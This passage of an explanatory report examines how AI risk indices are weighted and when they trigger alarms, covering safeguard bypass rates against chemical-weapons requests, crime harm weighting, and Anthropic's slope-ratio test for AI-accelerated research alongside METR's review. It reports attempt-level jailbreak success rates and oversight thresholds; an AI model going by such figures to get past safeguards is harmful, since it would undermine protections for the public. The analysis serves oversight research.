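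The choice of safeguard test also matters. On one test of harmful biology requests, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the requests, but on another only 15% did. Combining dangers in a single index could also allow improvement on one to hide a lack of progress on another. In May 2026, for example, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

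The right weight for a safeguard depends on how persistent attackers are. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt bypasses a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons in November 2026, this was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a fourfold difference. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon and a 76% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are probably correlated, which would lower both figures, but the stronger safeguard's advantage still shrinks with repeated attempts.

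### Severity weights for crime

An index of past incidents needs only a scale of severity, not estimates of probability, because the events have already happened. For example, according to the University of Cambridge, the Cambridge Crime Harm Index weights each offence by the number of days in prison that a first-time offender would receive at the lowest sentencing starting point for that offence.

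Severity weights can reverse a trend. Suppose a minor offence counts for one day and a serious one for 1,000. If minor offences fall from 1,000 to 700 while serious ones rise from two to three, the number of crimes falls by 30% but the harm index rises by 23%. The University of Cambridge's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)* suggests that police could use such an index to divide their resources according to harm, and that researchers could use it to judge experiments by the harm prevented.

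Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, who created the Cambridge index, wanted a scale that was democratic, reliable and cheap to use. They weighted offences by the starting points in sentencing guidelines rather than by maximum sentences or the average of actual ones. Sweden has no such guidelines, so *Designing the Swedish Crime Harm Index* compared five other scales, including the consensus of a panel of judges, minimum and maximum penalties, and average actual sentences. The Cambridge index also excludes offences found only because the police looked for them. A similar rule would help an index of AI incidents, since those counts also depend on monitoring.

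AI has no sentencing guidelines, but two American state laws offer a rough substitute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Treating these thresholds as equivalent makes one death or serious injury equal to $20 million in damage. The legislators meant to set a lower limit for catastrophes, not to put a price on injuries, so the figure is only a starting point, but it comes from elected officials rather than from the builder of the index.

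### Whether the guesses are worth making

Weights derived from threat models can look calculated when they rest on guesses. Jackson and colleagues warn that small changes in poorly known inputs can greatly change a risk model's output, and that there are no past catastrophes to check the model against. Adding detail to the model may give a false sense of accuracy.

But every other weighting scheme also implies guesses about harm. In the example with two tests, equal weights are correct only if a point on the biology test adds exactly 0.002 to the probability of an attack, because 100 × 0.002 equals 10 × 0.02. Factor analysis gives little weight to a danger signal that moves independently of the others, which assumes that a rise in it adds little harm. A builder can ignore these guesses if the index is only for comparing models, but not if it is for raising an alarm, because the index then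 treats different combinations of signals as equally good reasons to act.

Writing the guesses down lets others dispute them but does not make them accurate. A builder who thought 0.001 and 0.004 equally likely would use the average, 0.0025, and get weights of 0.56 for biology and 0.44 for cyber, which are nearly equal. The calculation is more useful when the estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, or when it shows that a signal tracks a step that is no longer scarce.

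Jackson and colleagues add that risk models can give different estimates of total harm but the same results for which safeguards would help most. This is useful for choosing safeguards, but an alarm usually depends on the total. Risk models also cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals may be too low, and an alarm based on them may come late.

A separate alarm for each threat removes the need to compare a biological attack with a cyber attack. Anterola and colleagues also keep their harm estimates out of the trigger. Their lowest cyber threshold is the first time a model completes the whole simulated network attack under fixed conditions, and they would keep it even if their dollar estimates changed. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the alarm, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval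 they chose, a single completion always meets this requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of 0.0025. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would have an 18% chance of triggering the alarm in ten attempts. Requiring two completions would cut that to less than 2%.

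## How far the alarm date moves when the weights change

Two builders who choose different weights may get alarm dates a week or a year apart. The gap depends mainly on how far apart the signals are, how fast the index is rising, and how each builder sets the threshold.

### A formula for small changes

Suppose the index I(t) reaches its threshold at time T, and the builder then moves a small amount of weight, d, from signal j to signal i. This changes the index at T by d(xᵢ − xⱼ). If signal i is higher than signal j, the new index is already above the threshold at T, so it must have crossed earlier. An index rising at a rate of I′(T) covers that distance in d(xᵢ − xⱼ)/I′(T) months, which gives

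shift in alarm date ≈ −d(xᵢ − xⱼ) / I′(T)

All values are taken at the original alarm date. Changing the weights moves the date most when the signals are at very different levels and the index is rising slowly. Shifting weight between two signals at the same level does not move the date, even if they measure different things.

In October 2026 the Bureau of AI's index scored 65.3 for what AI does on its own and 16.5 for what AI has broken, and the overall index had been rising by about one point a month. Moving five percentage points of weight from what AI has broken to what AI does on its own would add 0.05 × (65.3 − 16.5), or 2.4 points, to the index. An alarm set at a fixed level would then go off about two and a half months earlier.

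How far a growth alarm's date moves depends on the signals' growth rates instead of their levels, and on the index's acceleration instead of its growth. An index that grows at a nearly constant pace has almost no acceleration, so a small change in the weights can move the alarm by years or determine whether it goes off at all.

### Five schemes on the same data

This example uses an invented index with four signals on a common points scale. Each signal starts at zero and rises steadily, with random monthly noise that is independent of the noise in the others.

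| Signal | Growth per month | Noise (standard deviation) | Equal | Factor | Expert | Inverse-variance | Threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General benchmarks | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Cyber test | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| AI share of research work | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Incidents | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

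The inverse-variance weights follow from the noise column. The factor, expert and threat weights are invented, but each set is plausible. For example, incidents get almost no factor weight, as they would if they moved separately from everything else, and a builder who mainly fears cyber attacks might choose the threat weights.

The next table gives the month each index would cross its threshold if there were no noise. One column uses a threshold of 2 points for every index. The other sets each index's threshold at three standard deviations of its own noise.

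| Weights | Index growth per month | Index noise | Month, threshold of 2 points | Month, threshold of 3 standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.100 | 0.40 | 20.0 | 11.9 |
| Factor | 0.119 | 0.40 | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| Expert | 0.105 | 0.39 | 19.0 | 11.1 |
| Inverse-variance | 0.085 | 0.32 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Threat | 0.140 | 0.58 | 14.3 | 12.4 |

With the common threshold, the alarm dates span nine months. With thresholds scaled to the noise, the spread falls to about two months, and the threat-weighted index moves from the first to raise an alarm to the last.

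The formula is accurate for small weight changes but less so for large ones. If 0.05 of weight moves from incidents to the cyber test, starting from equal weights, the formula predicts that the 2-point alarm will come 0.05 × (4 − 1)/0.10 = 1.5 months earlier, and it actually comes 1.4 months earlier. For the whole move from equal to threat weights, the formula predicts 8 months, but the alarm comes only 5.7 months earlier because the index also rises faster under the new weights.

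### Why scaling the threshold narrows the gap

If every index has the same threshold, the alarm date depends only on how fast the index grows, and the fastest index grows 65% faster than the slowest. If the threshold is three standard deviations, the date depends on growth divided by noise, which differs by only 22% between the best and worst schemes. The cyber test grows fastest but is also noisy. Compared with equal weights, the threat weights raise the index's growth by 40% but its noise, and therefore its threshold, by 47%, so the alarm comes later.

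A small change can have the same effect. Starting from equal weights, moving 0.05 of weight from general benchmarks to the cyber test brings the 2-point alarm forward by about a month. But it delays the scaled alarm by about a week, even though scores on the cyber test grow twice as fast as scores on the benchmarks.

Part of the nine-month gap therefore arises because the same threshold is stricter for the inverse-variance index. A threshold of 2 points is 6.3 standard deviations of noise for that index but only 3.4 for the threat-weighted one. If the builders lowered the threshold to 1 point, and the noise followed a normal distribution, the threat-weighted index would have a 4% chance of a false alarm in each quiet month, compared with less than 0.1% for the inverse-variance index. Comparing their alarm dates without adjusting for this difference would make the threat weights look better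 than they are.

Scaling the threshold makes sense if the alarm only has to detect that a change has begun, but not if the threshold marks a level of danger, because a given amount of expected harm is just as serious when the index measuring it is noisier. In that case, the nine-month difference in alarm dates is a real disagreement about when the danger arrives, and the builders have to settle it by arguing about harm.

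Noise also makes alarms go off early, because one unusually high month is enough to cross the threshold. If the noise is normal and independent from month to month, the median alarm at a 2-point threshold would come in month 12 with threat weights and month 21 with inverse-variance weights. With scaled thresholds, the median would range from month 8 with factor weights to month 10 with threat weights. Noise therefore brings the alarms forward but leaves the spread between weighting schemes at about nine months with the 2-point threshold and two months with scaled thresholds.

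### When the narrow spread disappears

The two-month spread depends on several assumptions. The table shows how the scaled alarms change when either of two assumptions fails. In one case, the noise in every pair of signals has a correlation of 0.5, as it might if one unusually strong model pushed up several signals in the same month. In the other, incidents grow by 0.20 points a month and the cyber test by 0.05, the reverse of the original example.

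| Weights | Original example | Correlated noise | Growth rates swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 11.9 | 18.0 | 11.9 |
| Factor | 10.2 | 14.2 | 16.2 |
| Expert | 11.1 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Inverse-variance | 11.2 | 16.9 | 11.2 |
| Threat | 12.4 | 15.6 | 21.7 |

Correlated noise delays all the alarms, because averaging no longer cancels much of it. The equally weighted index relied most on averaging, so its alarm is delayed most, and the threat-weighted index moves up to second place.

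Swapping the growth rates has a larger effect. The spread in alarm dates grows to more than ten months, and the threat-weighted alarm comes almost a year after the inverse-variance one. In the original example, the signal with the largest threat weight also grew fastest, which partly made up for its noise. When incidents grow fastest instead, more than half of the threat-weighted index measures something that hardly changes. If the threat model is right, the builder could fairly reply that the alarm was meant for cyber attacks and should not react strongly to other incidents.

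The builder also has to know how noisy the index is. A standard deviation estimated from twelve quiet months is typically off by about 21%, and so is the threshold scaled to it. For the equally weighted index, that error moves the alarm by two and a half months, more than the difference between the best and worst of the five schemes. The alarm also comes two months early if the index starts at 0.2 when the builder believes it starts at zero.

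### The weights that detect a known change soonest

If the builder knows how each signal will grow, there is a best set of weights for the scaled alarm. Let b be the list of growth rates and Σ the table of noise variances and covariances. The index then grows at w′b a month and has a noise variance of w′Σw, so an alarm at k standard deviations goes off at

T = k√(w′Σw) / w′b

To make T as small as possible, the builder has to maximise growth relative to noise. At the maximum, a little extra weight on any signal must raise growth and noise by the same proportion. That happens when Σw is proportional to b, which means

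w ∝ Σ⁻¹b

If the noise is independent, each signal's best weight is proportional to its growth divided by its noise variance. In the example, these ratios are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05, which give weights of 0.47, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.06. With these weights, the alarm goes off at month 9.9, only about ten days earlier than with factor weights. If all the signals grew at the same rate, the best weights would be the inverse-variance weights.

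Hasselmann (1993) derived the same rule in *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change* to separate human influence on the climate from natural variation. He notes that many studies fit the data to the expected pattern of change, which removes much of the noise but does not give the best signal-to-noise ratio. In the example, fitting to the expected pattern amounts to weighting each signal by its growth alone, which would delay the alarm to month 11.7.

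The rule requires the builder to know how fast each signal will grow compared with the others, but not how large the change will be, because doubling every growth rate leaves the weights the same. Hasselmann assumes that climate models supply these relative growth rates. AI has no comparable simulations, and a builder who gets the rates wrong can do worse than one who uses equal weights. If the growth rates of incidents and the cyber test turn out to be swapped, the rule's weights raise the alarm at month 13.0, compared with 11.9 for equal weights.

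A test can do without the pattern by checking whether the four signals together have moved unusually far from their starting point in any direction. With the same false alarm rate, this test reaches an even chance of detecting the change in the example between months 12 and 13, and swapping the growth rates of incidents and the cyber test would not alter that date. It would also react if the signals fell. Hasselmann warns that this approach becomes much weaker as the number of signals grows, because each irrelevant one adds noise.

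The noise is also hard to measure. Hasselmann assumes that its statistical properties stay constant and that scientists can estimate them from natural variation. Most AI signals have been rising for as long as anyone has measured them, so there is no period without a trend from which to estimate the noise. Its properties are unlikely to stay constant either, because scores vary less as a benchmark nears its ceiling and monthly incident counts usually vary more as they rise.

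Correlated noise can also produce negative weights, as it does in forecast combination. If every pair of signals has a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on incidents in the example is −0.32, so a jump in incidents would lower the index.

Averaging over time can help more than better weights. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) describes a test that applies Hasselmann's weights and then sums the readings over a time window. If the noise is independent from month to month, a three-month average cuts its standard deviation by 42% and delays the index by one month. With averaging, the best weights raise the alarm at month 6.7. Equal weights raise it at month 7.8, two months earlier than the best weights do without averaging.

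### Testing a real index

A builder with real data can skip the formulas and recompute the alarm date under many different weights. Random weights usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The higher its concentration parameter, α, the closer the weights tend to be to equal. At α = 1, every possible set of weights is equally likely, including sets that put nearly all the weight on one signal.

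For each set of weights, the builder recomputes the index, resets the threshold if it depends on noise, and records the alarm date. In the example, with α = 1 and a threshold of 2 points, the median alarm date is month 20.8, and 80% of the dates fall between months 14.4 and 29.8. With α = 5, the 80% range narrows to about months 17 to 24. Readers therefore can't interpret a published range well unless the builder also states how widely the weights varied.

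Some sets of weights will not have triggered the alarm by the time of the test. The builder should count them, because leaving them out would make the alarm look earlier than it is. At month 18 of the example, 31% of the random indices with α = 1 would have passed 2 points. That percentage is probably the most useful single figure to publish, because it measures how widely builders with different views would share the alarm.

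The builder should also drop each signal in turn. The table shows this for equal weights, with the dropped signal's weight shared among the other three.

| Signal dropped | Month, threshold of 2 points | Month, threshold of 3 standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.0 | 11.9 |
| General benchmarks | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Cyber test | 30.0 | 18.4 |
| AI share of research work | 17.1 | 12.9 |
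| Incidents | 17.1 | 10.5 |

The alarm dates now span 13 months with the common 2-point threshold and 8 months with scaled thresholds, more than they did across the five weighting schemes. Dropping the cyber test delays the alarm most. Dropping general benchmarks doesn't change the date with the common threshold, because they grow exactly as fast as the index, but it delays the alarm with scaled thresholds by three months because they are one of the less noisy signals.

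### What tests on AI benchmarks have found

Published tests of AI indices mostly measure changes in rankings, not dates. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. With α = 5, which typically moves each weight about 7 percentage points from its equal share of 17%, the leading model changed in 19% of draws. It changed in 12% of draws with α = 10 and in 63% with α = 0.1, where one or two benchmarks usually dominate. With α = 1, 23 different models ranked first at least once.

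Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Dropping MMLU-Pro, the most redundant benchmark, moved the leading model to fourth place and shifted 1,477 of the 4,576 models by more than 100 places. When they kept only three benchmarks, chosen to overlap as little as possible, five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten. But dropping a benchmark is the same as setting its weight to zero, so the comparison is partly between large and small changes in the weights. The result still supports testing the list of signals as well as the weights, since index builders rarely consider a weight of zero once they have chosen a signal.

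Another study shows that a ranking can hide a change that would matter to an alarm. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations drawn from 26 benchmarks. They scored how often each model showed helpful behaviour and how often it avoided harmful behaviour. Their main results weight every conversation equally, so large benchmarks count for more. Two benchmarks, KORA and the Stanford Taxonomy, supply 52% of the conversations about harmful behaviour.

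Giving every benchmark the same weight lowered all ten models' scores on helpful behaviour by 1.5 to 3.6 points but did not change their order. A rule that flagged any model below 70% would have flagged five models under the original weights and seven under equal weights, a difference that comparing rankings would have missed. On avoiding harm, the order also changed, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second place to fourth.

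Leaving out either KORA or the Stanford Taxonomy also reversed the order of the top two models on helpful behaviour. But these models were only 0.2 points apart (95% interval −1.3 to 1.7), so the reversal is weak evidence of how much the weights matter.

Some rankings do stay the same when the weights change. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored four models on whether they finished psychology experiments, how accurately they performed, and whether their answers showed the patterns typical of people. It weighted these 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. Three other sets of weights, including one that counted only the human patterns, gave the same ranking. That is not very surprising, because the overall scores were at least 8.1 points apart. Excluding sessions with too little data to measure the human patterns did change the order of the lower three models, so the choice of data again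 mattered more than the weights.

A test's result can also depend on the weights it is centred on. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) compared its country rankings with those produced by random weights and by equal weights. Equal weights moved the rankings more, because the random weights stayed closer to the index's own, which give AI policy 0.6 and the engagement of civil society organisations 0.1. Switching to a geometric average changed the rankings most, partly because of how it treats zeros, and a builder who varies only the weights could miss this effect.

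A study from outside AI comes closer to testing an alarm. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026) examines ratings of how well positioning, navigation and timing systems withstand disruption. It draws random weights for seven categories and counts how often a system's rating flips, holding the threat constant so only the weights can change it. It repeats the test with the parameter α set to 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The same design would work for a warning index if it recorded the alarm date instead of the rating.

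### From a change in weights to a change in date

The research organisation METR has tested how its measure of AI progress, the time horizon, depends on the weights of individual tasks. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The current set has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR reduces the influence of large families by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 20 tasks therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as a family with one task.

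METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a distribution of dates for when AI would reach a time horizon of one month of work (167 hours), which is the right format for an alarm. METR applied 10,000 random changes for each of several sources of error, one of which combined different statistical settings with and without the family weights. The overall 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The forecast is now old, and METR attributed most of its uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results carry over to real-world work, neither of which the test covered.

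Later results allow a rough comparison between the effects of weights and those of other choices. Because time horizons grow exponentially, multiplying them all by a factor r shifts the date they reach any threshold by log₂(r) doubling times. With its current tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since GPT-2. The time-horizon effects in the table come from a METR (2026) research note on modelling assumptions, and the date shifts are calculated from those effects and this doubling time.

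| Change | Effect on time horizon | Shift in date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the family weights | Less than 10% | Up to 1 month |
| Fit a different success curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models | Up to 4 months later |
| Use a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | About 6.5 months either way |

The choice of tasks matters at least six times as much as the family weights. This comparison covers weights within a single measure of software ability, where most tasks give similar results. The formula for the shift in alarm date implies that weights would matter more in an index that mixed software tasks with incidents or safeguard failures, because those signals differ more from each other.

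The conversion also assumes that a change affects all models by the same factor and that progress is steady. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A small change in method can therefore change a time horizon a lot within that range. But models pass through the range quickly, so the alarm date moves less than the doubling time implies.

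A few tasks can decide whether an alarm goes off. When METR removed the 34 public tasks, most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five research engineering tasks. An alarm set at eight hours would have gone off for Opus 4.6 with the full set of tasks but not with the private tasks alone.

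## A capability index used as an alarm: Epoch's tests and Anthropic's slope ratio

In April 2026, Anthropic began measuring how fast a capability index was growing to check whether the company's own progress had sped up. The method came from Epoch AI, which had tested it a few months earlier on simulated and real data. The method is probably the best-documented growth alarm for AI, although nobody seems to have published a separate test of its weights.

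### The detector

Ho and colleagues take the capability scores from the statistical model behind the ECI and keep only frontier models, those that set a new record when they came out. They plot these scores against release date and fit a line that bends once. The date of the bend, called the breakpoint, is the one that best fits the data. The slope ratio is the growth rate after the breakpoint divided by the growth rate before it. The alarm goes off when the ratio passes a threshold, which was 2 in their test on real data.

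A slope ratio can be used as an alarm without setting a danger level. Doubling every index score, or adding 10 to each, leaves the ratio the same, which suits an index whose unit and zero point are arbitrary, but stretching one part of the scale more than another changes it. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-shaped curve that links capability to benchmark scores with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two versions fitted the benchmark scores about equally well, but they gave no slope ratio for the straight-line version, so it is unclear how much the result depends on the curve.

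### Error rates in simulations

To test how often the detector is right, Ho and colleagues simulated data in which they knew whether progress had sped up. In the simulation, capability rises steadily until a set date and faster after it, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the old pace. Each simulated model is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and scores close to 0% or 100% are excluded. The index estimates the models' capabilities from the remaining scores.

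The detector found a doubling of pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Detection took 4.1 times as long, on average, when the noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level. It was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did.

The effect of noise is close to what the theory of line fitting predicts. Suppose r frontier models come out each year, and their scores scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of σ. A slope fitted to L years of data then has a standard error of about

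√12 × σ / (√r × L^1.5)

If the noise rises eightfold, L has to grow by a factor of 8^(2/3), or 4, to keep the error the same. In the earlier example with five weighting schemes, inverse-variance weights gave an index with 20% less noise than equal weights. By the same formula, that would shorten the wait by 14% if the change in slope were the same under both.

By the same reasoning, the detector should find a fourfold acceleration in about half the time it takes to find a doubling. In the simulations it was only slightly faster, which surprised Ho and colleagues. One possible reason is that when models improve rapidly, more of their benchmark scores land near 100% and drop out of the data.

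When the simulated pace never changed, the detector still falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed. This is probably partly because the detector puts the bend wherever it fits best, so a few models that score high by chance near the end of the data can look like a new trend.

Suppose a builder thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled. Even if the detector never misses a real doubling, an alarm with a 38% false alarm rate raises that chance only to 40%. The chance would rise to 64% if the false alarm rate were 14%, and to 32% if it were 54%. Ho and colleagues accept that their detector is ad hoc, and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further.

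The threshold can also cause misses. If the pace has exactly doubled and the threshold is 2, the estimated ratio will fall below 2 about half the time, however much data there is. A builder who wants to catch most doublings needs a lower threshold, which will cause still more false alarms.

### The bend in 2024

On real data, the detector placed the breakpoint in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the breakpoint and 0.689 units a year after it, a ratio of 1.95. That was too low to trigger the alarm, though a threshold of 1.9 would have triggered it.

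That test used models from 2023 onwards because earlier data are sparse. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 older scores, the breakpoint moved to mid-2024 and the ratio fell to about 1.7. METR's time horizons gave a similar ratio of 1.75, as their doubling time fell from about seven months to four in 2024. The April breakpoint came several months before the rise of reasoning models, which Ho and colleagues think explains why progress after September 2024 slightly beat the earlier trend.

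Epoch AI's later and more careful analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, compares seven trend shapes, including a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several curves. For the line with a bend, it uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favors a more complex model only if it improves the fit enough. To be preferred over a straight line, the bend must reduce the squared error by about 39% with nine data points, but by only 17% with 40. A fixed threshold for the slope ratio does not adjust for the amount of data.

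### Anthropic's version

Anthropic calls its version of the index the AECI. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it covers about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not comparable.

Anthropic fitted the bent line to its own frontier models three times, with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the card, lists the slope ratios as 1.86, 2.00 and 4.28. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

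The second breakpoint gives a high ratio because only Mythos Preview comes after it. Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026, and Mythos Preview about two months later. If the score for Mythos Preview were three points too high, the error would add about 18 points a year to the growth rate and 1.1 to the ratio. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the same error would add about 0.5 to the ratio. Errors of this size are quite possible, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

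Anthropic checked whether the ratio held when it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also ran a walk-forward test, refitting the whole index at each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it comes out. This is the right check for an alarm, because if the alarm had gone off for most earlier releases, it would mean little when it went off again.

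The card gives no figures for either check. It describes the slope ratio as relatively stable when benchmarks or models are removed, but concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Both statements can be true if the ratio always stayed above 1, but readers can't tell whether it stayed above 2. A walk-forward record with no false alarms would also be limited evidence, because there have been so few releases. If none of five earlier releases had set off the alarm, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

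Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The company used the benchmarks that its staff regularly track, and acknowledged that this is also a selection. This choice also determines much of the weighting, because subjects covered by many of those benchmarks count for more.

### Four reasons for not blaming AI

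The bend mattered because one threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Such a speedup could start a feedback loop. Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up before Mythos Preview but gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace.

Anthropic's most direct evidence was that human researchers had made the advances it could identify. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had little significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic could support this evidence least in public because it considers the details of the research sensitive. In its overall decision, the company gave most weight to its daily use of Mythos Preview, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

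Anthropic also correctly pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, so it can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute. This is a weak reason for calm, because if each model's contribution appears only in its successors, an alarm based on the slope will always come at least one model late.

The other two reasons concerned productivity. Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift. It also followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or followed a method a human had specified.

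The productivity estimate is open to dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which capability depends on training compute and better algorithms, and algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In this model, doubling overall progress takes a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms, which requires a labour uplift equal to the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times for late 2026, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's April estimate implies that doubling progress would take an uplift of about forty times. Staff were informally reporting about twelve times by November, which would be enough in Cotra's model but far too little by Anthropic's estimate.

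### Why the slope ratio is not the company's threshold

The threshold in force in April required AI automation to cause a dramatic acceleration, such as a doubling. The slope ratio measures acceleration from any cause, including more staff, more computing power or a human discovery. Anthropic therefore used the ratio to rule out AI-driven acceleration, reasoning that if overall progress had not sped up, AI could not be speeding it up much.

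That inference can fail if other sources of progress slow down at the same time. If growth in computing power stalled while AI doubled the output of research, the index might keep rising at its old pace. A test used to rule something out must also rarely miss it, and the published simulations provide more information about how quickly the detector finds an acceleration than about how often it misses one entirely.

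Anthropic revised the policy in July 2026. According to Cotra, its threshold for dramatic acceleration now requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the change be plausibly attributable to AI automation. The baseline is therefore a particular period in the company's history, whereas a slope ratio uses whatever comes before the breakpoint.

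### From Opus 4.7 to Mythos 5.1

The next models did not continue the jump. Anthropic calculated that Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the trend line through its frontier models up to Opus 4.6, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The trend rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. On Epoch's separate cyber index, it had been about seven months ahead.

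Opus 4.7 could not change the slope ratio, however, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not count as a frontier model. Counting only record-setting models makes sense for tracking the best models, but it excludes evidence of a return to trend until a model sets a new record. If luck or a favorable mix of benchmarks inflates one record, the detector registers a jump and then a long gap.

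Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 161.3, which is on the long-run trend line. It later scored Opus 5 at 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and then Mythos 5.1 at 161.98. The three scores are within a point of each other, while the interval for Opus 5 covers about eight months of progress at the earlier pace. Because Anthropic refits the scale over time, the small differences between these scores don't reliably measure growth.

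Anthropic's conclusions did not change much either. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, described the acceleration of research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace that the company could attribute to AI.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, a broader review of dangers, Anthropic still judged the threshold unmet but was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE. The report also covered an unreleased internal model, "Model 2", which was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz equates that lead with about a month of progress. He suspects the figure is too low, because Anthropic built the model for internal use and may not have given it a broad range of skills. Model 2 did much better than earlier models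 on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. That test is more relevant to the threshold, but an index of general capability would give it little weight.

### METR's estimate

The fullest outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can verify only part of the argument.

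Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

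Whether these figures amount to a doubling depends on how the threshold is interpreted. If overall progress has to double and AI only has to be a plausible cause, the ratio of 1.9 is just short. If AI has to double the pace by itself, the ratio is further short. Assuming AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it raises the pace to only 1.72 by itself, and the overall ratio would have to reach 2.25. If METR's confidence interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, the true ratio has about a 40% chance of being above 2 and about a 20% chance of being above 2.25. These estimates leave out the uncertainty about AI's share and about the choice of analysis.

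METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar view. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public Risk Report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and that METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one of its indicators. A company that treats 1.97 as not yet two is applying its rule correctly, but the measurement is far too imprecise to distinguish the two numbers.

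By early November, Anthropic had warned in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 9 the company released its next model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and again decided that the model did not trigger the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and cites METR's estimate from a few days earlier.

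### Another explanation for the bend

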